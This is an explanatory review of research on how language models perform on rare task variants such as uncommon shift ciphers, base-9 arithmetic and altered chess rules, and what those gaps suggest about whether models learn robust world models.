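# Language model failures on unfamiliar tasks and what they show about learned world models

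## Novel tasks, world models and the argument that connects them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, a word or a piece of a word at a time. Such models often do well on the common version of a task and worse on a version that follows the same principle but appears less often in writing, such as a sum in an unusual number base or a coded message with an unusual key. Since 2023 researchers have measured many of these gaps, and some conclude from them that language models lack robust world models of the kind people and animals have. A world model is, roughly, an internal representation of the states of a domain and how they change, which a system uses to predict or act. Researchers use both "novel task" and "world model" for several different things, so assessing that conclusion requires defining both terms first.

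### How language models learn

Training starts with next-word prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough training on enough text, the network can continue almost any text, including text that poses a question.

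The training distribution is the range of text a model learned from and how often each kind appears. A problem is out-of-distribution when similar problems are rare or absent in that text, which is a matter of degree. For commercial models, outsiders usually have to estimate this by counting examples in public collections of web pages, because they cannot inspect the training text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that training a model to predict words in Internet text should affect its behaviour even on quite different tasks, such as arithmetic. They distinguished task probability, which is how often examples of a task appear in the training distribution, from output probability, which is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, regardless of the question. Neither affects which answer is correct, so the accuracy of a system that simply carried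 out the task would not depend on either.

A word predictor can do more than repeat what it has practised. GPT-3 (2020) could learn a new mapping from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025) reviews this behaviour, called in-context learning.

Language models later came to write a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. At first, users prompted it with a cue such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a useful chain of thought without the cue. Reinforcement learning makes a chain more likely when it is rewarded, for instance for ending in a correct answer. McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate reasoning models, and in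 most experiments they asked for the answer directly.

### Three kinds of novelty

Shift ciphers make the differences easy to see. A shift cipher encodes a message by replacing each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. To decode it, the reader counts the same number of places backward. A shift of *k* places is called rot-*k*; rot-13, for example, turns CAT into PNG. People use rot-13 in online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so Internet text contains a fair amount of it.

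A new message in rot-13 is a new instance. Only its surface form (the words, names, symbols and numbers that state the problem) has changed, but the underlying structure, meaning the rules and relations that determine the right answer whatever the surface form, is the same.

Decoding a rot-12 message is a new task variant because the same general procedure solves it with a different parameter. CAT becomes OMF, and the reader counts back twelve places instead of the thirteen used for rot-13. McCoy and colleagues picked tasks like this one because the simplest method works equally well for every shift. They wrote that someone who decodes a rot-13 message might be assumed to know the method and therefore to be able to decode any other shift. But GPT-4 was more accurate on shifts that are more common in Internet text, where, by their count, rot-13 appears over 100 times as often as rot-12.

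In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built a more specific kind of task variant, the counterfactual task, which replaces a default assumption with a stated alternative. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in base 10 but 63 in base 9, where a column carries once it reaches nine. Both sums use the same procedure of adding columns and carrying. Wu and colleagues wanted conditions that depart from what most text takes for granted, but they did not claim that their alternatives were missing from the models' training text.

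Now suppose that nobody names the cipher. The reader learns only that CAT becomes DCW and DOG becomes EQJ, and has to encode SUN. No single shift fits. The rule that does fit moves the first letter one place, the second two and the third three, which gives TWQ. This is a structurally novel task for anyone who has practised only fixed shifts: the rules, or the combination of rules, differ from those practised, so no known procedure fits unchanged. The solver has to find a rule before applying it. (If the hidden rule had turned out to be rot-12, finding it would still have been extra work, but the rest would have been a familiar procedure.)

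Researchers have built tests of this kind. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tests whether models can recover messages from short texts encrypted by an unknown mechanism. In a task from *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025), the model has to run its own experiments. It submits one string per turn and sees the output of a fixed hidden rule. After a set number of turns, it must apply the rule to new strings itself.

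McCoy and colleagues varied the messages and the shift, but they always told the model which shift was in use and showed it an encoded example. Their results therefore concern new instances and new task variants, and alone they provide little evidence about structurally novel tasks. A model might be good at guessing hidden rules but still make mistakes when counting letters, or it might decode all 25 shifts perfectly but be unable to work out the rule behind DCW.

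The three kinds also depend on what a learner has already seen. Books and websites describe ciphers whose shift changes from letter to letter, so the SUN puzzle may not be new to a model trained on them. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) observe in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that training on Internet-scale data eases the problem of unfamiliar inputs partly by bringing more situations into the training distribution, but they doubt that any dataset could cover every case.

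Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the training data themselves. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from scratch on strings of letters and two operations, rot-13 and a rotation that moves the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applied two operations in a row. On combinations used in training, the networks got the entire chain of steps and the answer right 100% of the time. This fell to 0.01% on a new combination of operations that had both appeared in training, and to zero when one operation was absent from training. Adding a small amount of the missing material, about 0.015% of the data, was generally enough to improve performance quickly. The networks were trained only on letter puzzles, so the results don't show where a commercial model would fail, but they do show that performance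 can depend heavily on whether a particular combination was in the training data.

Zhao and colleagues also put the idea into a formula. Let Δ be the distance between the training distribution and the distribution of test problems, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any one set of problems. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

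where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected error on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ the average error on the *n* training examples, and *B* the largest error possible on a single problem. The formula sets a ceiling on error and no floor. Once Δ passes one half, the ceiling is higher than the worst possible error and rules nothing out. A ten-line program that counts letters would decode rot-12 perfectly, however far rot-12 lay from the examples its author had used to check it. How a learner actually does on distant problems depends on its inductive bias, the way it extrapolates when the data allow several answers, and that is something only experiments can reveal.

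### Three senses of "world model"

The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that evolution depends on an agent's actions. The model needs to capture only the parts of the environment that matter for prediction and control. However, *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no agreed precise definition, and the experiments on language models use it in at least three senses.

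Wu and colleagues use "world model" to mean the set of stated conditions under which someone performs a task. They write a task as a function $f_w: X \to Y$, which maps an input *x* to an output *y* under conditions *w*. For arithmetic, *w* includes the number base; for a shift cipher, it would include the shift. These conditions are written in the prompt, and the definition does not refer to the inside of the network. If the problems are equally hard under both sets of conditions, a system that is robust in this sense is about as accurate after *w* changes as before.

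Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, say that a network contains a world model when a simple function can read a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Researchers usually look for such a function by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the world from those activations. Li and colleagues add conditions to keep the definition from becoming trivial. An equally simple function must not be able to read the same state directly from the input, because then the network would have done no interesting computation. The state must also not be already explicit in the output. To count as causal, the state must also affect the network's output.

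Their example is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and at one, it wrote positive text. To show the same thing in a cipher task, researchers would need to find a pattern of activity that encodes the current shift, and show that changing the encoded shift from 13 to 12 changes the decoded letters accordingly.

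Li and colleagues' criterion is weaker than the survey's in that it does not require the network to simulate the effects of actions. They also allow for local world models, which operate only on some inputs, and suspect that a general-purpose system may contain only these. If a world model were robust in this sense, researchers could still read it, and it would still influence the output, on inputs far from those where they found it.

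Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a different standard, which is full recovery of a domain's states and transitions. A model meets it if, from every state, it can produce exactly the sequences the domain allows. This requires coherence, meaning that the model treats histories alike when they lead to the same state and distinguishes them when they lead to different states. In the alphabet, moving five places and then seven ends at the same letter as moving twelve, so the same moves may follow either route. A model is robust if this consistency holds throughout the domain, including in related tasks that training did not cover. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, and these planned routes well until the researchers introduced detours.

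A system can meet one of these standards but not another. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a giant lookup table of move sequences. Its behaviour would be perfectly coherent, but they see little use in saying it has a model of the game. Conversely, a network may hold a readable state that affects its output but also rely on rough shortcuts that sometimes give the wrong move.

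### The argument from failures to missing world models

The inference from poor performance on unfamiliar tasks to a difference between minds and language models has four steps.

1. A system that used a robust world model would stay about equally accurate when a problem changes but the principle behind it does not.
2. Language models do not stay equally accurate under such changes.
3. So their answers do not come wholly from a robust world model.
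4. People and animals have such models, so the representations inside language models differ from theirs.

Steps 1 and 2 concern a model's accuracy, which an experimenter can measure without looking inside the model, while steps 3 and 4 concern what produces that accuracy. The first three steps follow the reasoning of Wu and colleagues, although they wrote about general procedures rather than world models. They reasoned that a model with a general, transferable procedure should score about the same on default and counterfactual tasks. In 2023 they tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, which scored consistently lower on the counterfactual tasks. They concluded that the models' ability rested "at least in part" on behaviour specific to the default conditions. The qualifier is needed because the models still did better than chance on most tasks.

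Others draw stronger conclusions. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) cites failures of reasoning agents on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi as a sign of "brittle task abstractions", and proposes adding an explicit world model to language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, saying that language models never form proper world models of anything, by which he means persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of entities. His main example is chess. ChatGPT could correctly state that a queen may not jump over a knight and then make that move in a game, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, also played illegal moves.

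Marcus supports step 4 with evidence from navigation. A wandering ant keeps a running record of its position and can head straight home. Following the psychologist Randy Gallistel, Marcus takes this as evidence that even simple animals maintain and update models of the world. Rats have cells that respond to location, which are part of the evidence for cognitive maps, internal representations of an environment's layout that support new routes. Mineault and colleagues say that mammals, birds and cephalopods cope well with situations far from anything they have met. They report that researchers often credit this ability in humans to recombining familiar parts and keeping the causes of things separate. For example, someone who represents colour apart from shape can recognise a pink elephant at first sight. McCoy and colleagues did not take this last step. They tested no people, and wrote only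 that they would expect human accuracy to vary less from one shift to the next.

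## How the frequency of tasks and answers affects accuracy

McCoy and colleagues predicted where language models would fail by asking what problem training had shaped them to solve. Biologists often reason about animals this way. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, relatives that depend much less on buried seeds. This reasoning can also explain weaknesses. Some biologists attribute lower back pain in humans to walking upright with a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

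Using a next-word predictor to decode ciphers is a similar mismatch. McCoy and colleagues expected it to cause trouble even in deterministic tasks, where the input fixes a single right answer. They made three predictions:

- Output probability: models are more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text.
- Task probability: models are more accurate on task variants that are common in training text than on rare variants that are no harder.
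- Input probability: models are sometimes more accurate when the text they have to work on is likely, but this matters less than the probability of the answer.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) derived all three from Bayes' rule and tested them on five models instead of the original two.

### Why a likely wrong answer can win

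Given an input, a good text predictor should produce the output with the highest probability P(output | input). Bayes' rule splits this quantity into two parts:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input}) \propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate output explains the input. For a cipher, it is the probability of seeing the given coded text if the candidate were the original message. The prior, P(output), is the probability of the candidate regardless of the input.

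An exact decoder would give the right message a positive likelihood and every other message a likelihood of zero. Zero times any prior is still zero, so the prior could not change the answer. But a neural network estimates likelihoods from examples, and its estimates are rarely exactly zero. A wrong message can keep a small likelihood, and if it is much more common in text than the right one, its likelihood times its prior can be higher than the right message's.

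GPT-4 made an error that fits this account on a rot-13 message about names that "were chanted for security reasons". It wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 these words become *punatrq* and *punagrq*, which differ by one letter. To see how the prior could cause such an error, take some illustrative numbers (they are not measurements of GPT-4). Say the model's estimated likelihood is 0.90 for "chanted" and 0.05 for "changed", and "changed" is 100 times as probable in that sentence. If there are no other candidates, then

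$$P(\text{changed}\mid\text{input}) = \frac{0.05 \times 100}{0.05 \times 100 + 0.90 \times 1} = \frac{5}{5.9} \approx 0.85$$

The coded text favours "chanted" by 18 to 1, but the prior favours "changed" by 100 to 1, so the model answers "changed". If more practice had sharpened the likelihoods to 0.99 for "chanted" and 0.001 for "changed", the probability of "changed" would drop to about 9% with the same prior, and the model would get the word right.

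The frequency of the task should also matter, because a model that has seen few examples of a task will have noisier likelihoods, so the prior can more easily lead it to a wrong answer. Rare inputs could add noise for the same reason. However, neural networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones, while a new task requires a harder kind of generalisation. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected the probability of the input to matter only when the model needs a fact about that particular input.

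If a model has learned almost nothing about how a task works, its likelihoods are close to uniform and its answers depend almost entirely on the prior. The answers should then be fluent but have little to do with the input, as GPT-4's often were on rare shift ciphers. Given a rot-10 message about a professor who had founded a university and a newspaper, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

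McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system with this problem to solve should behave somewhat as if it computed a likelihood and a prior, not that language models actually compute them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the argument as a computational-level analysis, the vision scientist David Marr's term for an account of what problem a system solves rather than how it solves it. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text, not just one trained on next-word prediction, to be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and any statistical learner to be sensitive to the frequency of tasks.

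### How the experiments worked

The 2023 experiments covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the 2024 version added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The 11 tasks included shift ciphers, Pig Latin, reversing a list of words, counting, sorting, forming acronyms and applying a linear function to a number.

McCoy and colleagues made three sets of 100 sentences to vary the probability of the answer. The high-probability set came from a news site and included "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the medium-probability set, they used another language model to replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, producing sentences such as "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the low-probability set, they shuffled the words of the medium set, so that sentence became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The medium and low sets share their vocabulary, so unusual words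 can't explain a difference between them. They estimated each sentence's probability with GPT-2, an older and smaller model.

The researchers estimated how often each task appeared in the models' training data by counting examples in two public collections, C4 and the Pile, and assuming that the real training distributions were similar.

Language models read text as tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so they might fail at ciphers simply because they don't know how words are spelled. To check this, McCoy and colleagues asked models to spell 1,000 words, each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8% of them correctly and GPT-4 99.9%. The models knew how the words were spelled, but they may still have had trouble using that knowledge in a longer calculation.

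### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one, although the shift and instructions were the same. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words was 97% when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% when it was a shuffled one. For translating Pig Latin into English, the figures were 83% and 28%.

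The largest drop came in a task called article swapping. The researchers took a sentence, swapped each "a", "an" or "the" with the word after it, and asked the model to undo the swap. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.83 on ordinary sentences and 0.02 on shuffled ones. In one wrong answer, it rearranged the shuffled words into a near-sentence that began "It flew with a few kinds". This task separates the effects of input and answer probability less well than rot-13 does, because the input and the answer share nearly all their words and so tend to be probable or improbable together. After further experiments, McCoy and colleagues judged that the probability of the answer was the more likely cause of the drop.

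The "chanted" error came from a more targeted test. The researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar-looking word that was grammatical but unlikely, so a group might collaborate with "otters" instead of "others". Both GPT models restored the likely word more often than they gave the correct one. I find this more persuasive than the drop in accuracy alone. Many things could make shuffled sentences harder, but the Bayesian account also predicts which wrong answer will appear.

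The pattern also appeared in counting. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of up to 100 words and asked how long each list was. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, the numbers people write most often. Small numbers are easier to count to and more common, so the researchers also compared common numbers with their immediate neighbours. The models were still more accurate on the common numbers.

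The size of the effect varied a lot. When GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, its accuracy was 76% if the result was a common word and 67% if it was a rare one. Claude 3 showed no significant effect on that task. Gemini 1.0 decoded no ciphers, so its cipher scores could not show an effect.

### Common and rare versions of a task

For task probability, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of variants that differ in frequency but take about the same work. These are the 2023 results for GPT-4:

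| Task | Common variant | Accuracy | Rare variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13 | 0.51 | Shift of 2 | 0.02 |
| Encode a sentence | Pig Latin | 0.39 | Boar Etruscan | 0.13 |
| Form an acronym | First letters | 0.76 | Second letters | 0.03 |
| Apply a linear function | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 0.33 | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0.00 |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 0.80 | Reverse alphabetical order | 0.32 |

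Pig Latin moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmay". Boar Etruscan, which the researchers invented, adds "uv" instead, so "main" becomes "ainmuv". The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no particular use.

Shift ciphers allowed the most detailed comparison, because there are 25 of them. GPT-4 scored at least 0.50 on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in C4, and under 0.03 on every other shift. Difficulty can't easily explain this. GPT-4 scored 0.82 on a shift of 1 and 0.76 on a shift of 3, so it should have handled a shift of 2 easily if it was counting through the alphabet.

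Scoring by whole sentences could hide a decent procedure, because a decoder that got each letter right 95% of the time would get a 50-letter sentence entirely right only about 8% of the time. But when GPT-4 failed on rare shifts, its answers were far from correct. Its rot-10 answers were on average 68.4 single-character edits away from the right sentence, compared with 3.4 for rot-13.

Alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order in C4, but ascending and descending numerical order are about equally common. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in either direction (0.82 and 0.80), so its difficulty with reverse alphabetical order was not a general difficulty with sorting in reverse.

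Frequency did not always predict accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained fewer online forums than C4, where rot-13 is popular, and more explanations of ciphers, which tend to use the smaller shifts. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily an account that relies on estimated frequencies can be adjusted to fit results that contradict the estimates.

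Claude 3 was an exception in that it did well on some rare shifts. McCoy and colleagues took this to suggest that it decoded in a more general way than the other models. It still did best around the familiar shift of 13, where its accuracy jumped. So even a model of that generation could favor common variants and also have some ability to apply a procedure to rare ones.

### The weaker effect of the input

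To vary the probability of the input, the researchers asked the models in some tasks to encode English sentences rather than decode them. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of ordinary sentences into rot-13 and 11% of shuffled ones. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 in reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms, and in counting the effects were mostly tiny and inconsistent in direction.

Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same function, because moving 13 places forward or back in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result. GPT-4 nevertheless scored 51% when it turned gibberish into ordinary sentences and only 21% when it turned ordinary sentences into gibberish. GPT-4 evidently had more trouble writing unlikely text than reading it.

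The frequency of the input greatly affected accuracy in only one task, recalling birthdays. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned. A model can't work out a birthday from a name, so the date has to have been in its training data. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that memorisation is part of the reason whenever a model's accuracy depends on the frequency of the input. For example, a model may have memorised the rot-13 forms of particular words instead of learning the rule.

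### Harder does not mean impossible

McCoy and colleagues concluded only that some tasks are harder than others for LLMs, and explicitly did not claim that LLMs can't do the harder ones. They could therefore use plain prompts that asked directly for the answer. To show that rot-12 is harder than rot-13, they only had to prompt for both in the same way, whereas showing that models cannot decode rot-12 would have required trying every promising prompt.

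The analysis also leaves out the further tuning on instructions and human preferences that all the tested chatbots had gone through. It covers only next-word prediction, which makes up most of their training.

Effects this large are relevant to world models because they mean that GPT-4 did not produce its direct answers solely by counting back through the alphabet. But the model cannot write down its working when it answers directly, and a general procedure might become apparent only when it can decode the message one letter at a time.

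### What written steps change

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 on decoding seven-letter strings encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. The original strings ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The prompt showed the models how to decode a message letter by letter.

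Writing out the steps raised GPT-4's average accuracy to 32%, from zero on most shifts. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and kept the same structure, GPT-4 became nearly perfect. It could therefore do the arithmetic that a shift cipher requires, but could not apply it reliably to letters. Supplying each letter's position in the alphabet helped, but GPT-4 was still more accurate on rot-13 than on other shifts.

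Three factors affected accuracy on the letter tasks. The first was the probability of the answer. With rot-13, GPT-4 got 70 of 100 common words right and 26 of 100 nonsense strings. The second was memorisation, which showed up as a jump in accuracy at a shift of 13. The third was the amount of work. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, which makes sense if the model takes the shorter way round the alphabet and each move carries some risk of error. A shift of *n* then needs min(*n*, 26 − *n*) moves per letter, so a shift of 25 needs only one move forward.

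On shifts from 20 to 23, many of GPT-4's wrong letters were the ones it would have reached by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction. Memorised answers would be unlikely to produce these errors, which look more like those of a system that carries out a real procedure unreliably. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as a mixture of memorisation and noisy, probabilistic reasoning.

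The final answers did not always follow from the steps. A model might write the letters S, T, A, Z and then conclude that the word is "STAY". This tendency helps when the steps contain a mistake and the right answer is a real word, but hurts when the right answer is "STAZ". In Prabhakar and colleagues' rot-13 tests, GPT-4's written steps were fully correct for 16 of 100 common words and 16 of 100 nonsense strings, but its final answers were correct for 70 of the words and 26 of the strings. The whole difference arose when the model put the letters together. For 55 of the common words, it reached the right answer from faulty steps.

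The same thing happened with a shift of 4, though GPT-4 could rely less on a memorised answer. It produced correct steps for 21 nonsense strings and then gave a wrong final answer for 14 of them. This is close to what the Bayesian account predicts, since the steps already contained the right letters and the final answers still moved towards more probable text.

The steps did matter, however, because GPT-4 had to write out each letter to use it. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell back to about the level of direct answers.

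### Reasoning models and later tests

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether training a model to reason would remove these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they tested the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1 on a subset of their original tasks.

The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy on shift ciphers, which ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them is not obviously smaller than GPT-4's.

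However, o1 did about as well on rare task variants as on common ones in the original datasets, and its accuracy was often close to perfect. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4 on second letters. So by late 2024, a language model could carry a procedure over to an unfamiliar variant, at least for the variants in these datasets.

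Differences in accuracy can be hard to see when scores are near 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, and it did substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also combined rare shift ciphers with improbable messages. o1 decoded rot-12 about as well as rot-13 on ordinary sentences, but it did better on rot-13 when the sentences were less probable.

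OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported how many tokens it took, which gives another measure of difficulty. For shift ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare variant than on the common one, even though it was about equally accurate on both. In the other three pairs of tasks, the counts were nearly the same. So for some tasks, o1 made up for unfamiliarity by reasoning for longer, which is a real improvement in ability but doesn't mean that both variants were equally easy for it.

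McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probability could still affect the model's answers. The model generates its chain of thought as text, so it may favour likely words there as it does elsewhere, and it may favour lines of reasoning that end in plausible-looking answers. They could not check either idea because the chains of thought were hidden.

Models without this reasoning training had also improved by then. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o in December 2024 on 25 English texts and 25 texts of nonsense words. GPT-4o wrote out the letter mappings as it decoded, without being told to. It got 100% of the English texts right at a shift of 3, 80% at 6 and 68% at 9. GPT-4 had scored almost nothing on the two rarer shifts. On nonsense words, GPT-4o got 28%, 40% and 32%.

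Musawi and Lu attribute the gap between English and nonsense to contamination, meaning that the model had memorised the encoded forms of particular English words. That may be part of the explanation, but the work of Prabhakar and colleagues suggests another, that the model makes mistakes on both kinds of text and its expectations about English correct many of the mistakes in the English text. The two explanations are hard to separate with these data.

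Musawi and Lu also found that GPT-4o could state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it. They asked it to write a table of all the letter mappings before giving its answer. The tables were correct, but with a shift of 9, only 2% of its answers on English texts were correct. This resembles Marcus's example of ChatGPT making an illegal queen move.

*CipherBank* (2025) tested reasoning models on a wider range of codes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, averaged 57.72 out of 100 over nine ciphers, compared with 18.17 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 scored above 70 on six of the ciphers and below 2 on two others. Models generally did better on recognisable text, such as quotations from Shakespeare. *CipherBank* interprets this as a sign that the models rely on expectations about language instead of strictly following the decryption rules.

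These scores come from models from 2024 and early 2025 and do not measure the gaps in the much stronger models of late 2026. Scores are also harder to interpret when a model can run code, because it may write a short program to decode the message, and that program works the same way for every shift and every string. McCoy and colleagues reported, from informal use only, that a version of GPT-4 with this ability did much better on their tasks. They regard this as support for their view, since the exact procedure then runs outside the word predictor. Where the procedure runs hardly matters to someone who just wants the message decoded, but a test of the combined system can't settle what the network itself has learned.

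### Improbable and impossible events

Ciphers are an unusual use of language, so a model could be bad at them and still understand everyday events well. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) looked for the influence of probability on how models handle everyday events by comparing sentences about unlikely events with sentences about impossible ones.

In one pair of sentences, a car gets a parking ticket from either an explorer or a brake. An explorer giving the ticket would be strange but possible, while a brake giving it is impossible, even though the word "brake" is closely related to cars. The researchers computed the probability each model assigned to each sentence, without asking it any questions, and counted the model as correct if it gave the possible event the higher probability.

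They tested 35 base models, which are trained to predict the next word but not tuned as chatbots, from families that included Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The models did well when the possible event was also typical, worse when it was unusual, and worse still when the impossible sentence contained a word related to the topic. In the hardest kind of comparison, like the one between the explorer and the brake, every model performed at or below chance. The pattern held in English and Mandarin.

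Michaelov and colleagues tracked the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, during training. On the easier comparisons, the models improved with training, and the largest ended up with the best scores. On the hardest comparison, accuracy never rose above chance, and if anything, it got worse in the larger models.

The cipher experiments ask the model to find the one right answer, whereas this test measures the probability it assigns to each sentence. A model trained to predict text learns what people write, which is only loosely connected to what can happen. Hardly anyone writes about explorers or brakes issuing tickets, so the training text gives little direct guidance on which sentence should rank higher. A chatbot might easily explain that brakes cannot issue tickets even if its base model assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability.

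The range of events was also narrow. There were only 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs, and every impossible sentence put a lifeless thing in a role that requires a living one. The frequency of individual words affected the results too, which Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound. Still, their findings show that a base model's raw predictions can track a sentence's topic more closely than whether the event it describes is possible. The network might also represent internally whether the event is possible, even if its next-word probabilities don't reflect it.

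## Familiar procedures under changed rules, names and numbers

Researchers can alter a familiar task by changing one of its rules while keeping the general procedure, for example by setting an addition problem in base 9 instead of base 10, or by starting a chess game with the knights and bishops swapped. They can also keep every rule and change only the names or numbers, for example by retelling a puzzle about stacking blocks with unrelated words for "block" and "stack".

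A drop in accuracy after renaming is more direct evidence than a drop after a rule change that a model depends on surface form. After renaming, the old solution still works once the model translates it into the new names. A rule change usually makes the old answer wrong, and the model can fail at noticing the new rule, keeping to it or running the procedure with it.

### How to test a changed rule

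Wu and colleagues write $f_w(x)$ for a task *f* applied to an input *x* under conditions *w*. An ordinary test keeps *w* fixed and tries new inputs. A model can do well on such a test because its training text contained the same or very similar questions. Wu and colleagues instead kept *f* and changed *w* from the usual conditions, $w^{\text{default}}$, to altered ones, $w^{\text{cf}}$ (for "counterfactual").

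Take the sum 27 + 62, which is 89 in base 10. In base 9, where 8 is the highest digit, the solver works as follows:

1. The right-hand column is 7 + 2, which is nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1.
2. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is nine again, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1.
3. The answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9.

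A model that answers 89 may have ignored the words "base 9", or understood them but failed to apply them. To tell these cases apart, Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the new rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, 20 comes after 18. Half of their 200 test numbers ended in the highest digit of the base, so the model had to carry, and the rest ended in 0.

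Wu and colleagues built a similar check for programming. Python counts the positions in a list from 0, and they invented a version called ThonPy that counts from 1. Position 4 of "qrstu" is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. A model that gets such questions right but fails on longer ThonPy programs has picked up the rule but can't apply it reliably. The checks are imperfect because Wu and colleagues chose the easier questions by intuition, and the ThonPy check itself requires the model to work out the output of a small piece of code.

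### What GPT-4 lost

GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models tested. These are the results for its March 2023 version when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check, changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10: 98.2% | Base 9: 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict a program's output | Count from 0: 73.5% | Count from 1: 24.8% | 90.9% |
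| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Standard start: 87.8% | Knights and bishops swapped: 53.6% | 100% |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | Usual directions: 98.0% | Directions rotated by 180°: 9.0% | 100% |

Misunderstanding the changed rules can explain only a small part of these losses. In base 9, GPT-4 named the next number correctly 90% of the time but got fewer than 40% of sums right.

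Wu and colleagues chose chess openings that were legal under one starting position and illegal under the other, so a model that judged them all by the standard rules would have got almost all of them wrong. GPT-4 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. It could say where the swapped pieces started, but it did not apply the new rules or keep consistently to the old ones.

In the directions task, the model read where three objects stood in a room (for example, to the north or east) and gave their coordinates. GPT-4 also had to write out the coordinates for each of the four directions in the same answer. It did this correctly every time but then usually put the objects in the wrong places. GPT-4o later failed in a similar way when it wrote correct cipher tables but could not decode with them. GPT-4's accuracy was 24% when the directions were rotated by 90°, 9% at 180° and 13% at 270°.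 The last two results are below the roughly 17% expected from guessing, so at least some of the errors were probably systematic.

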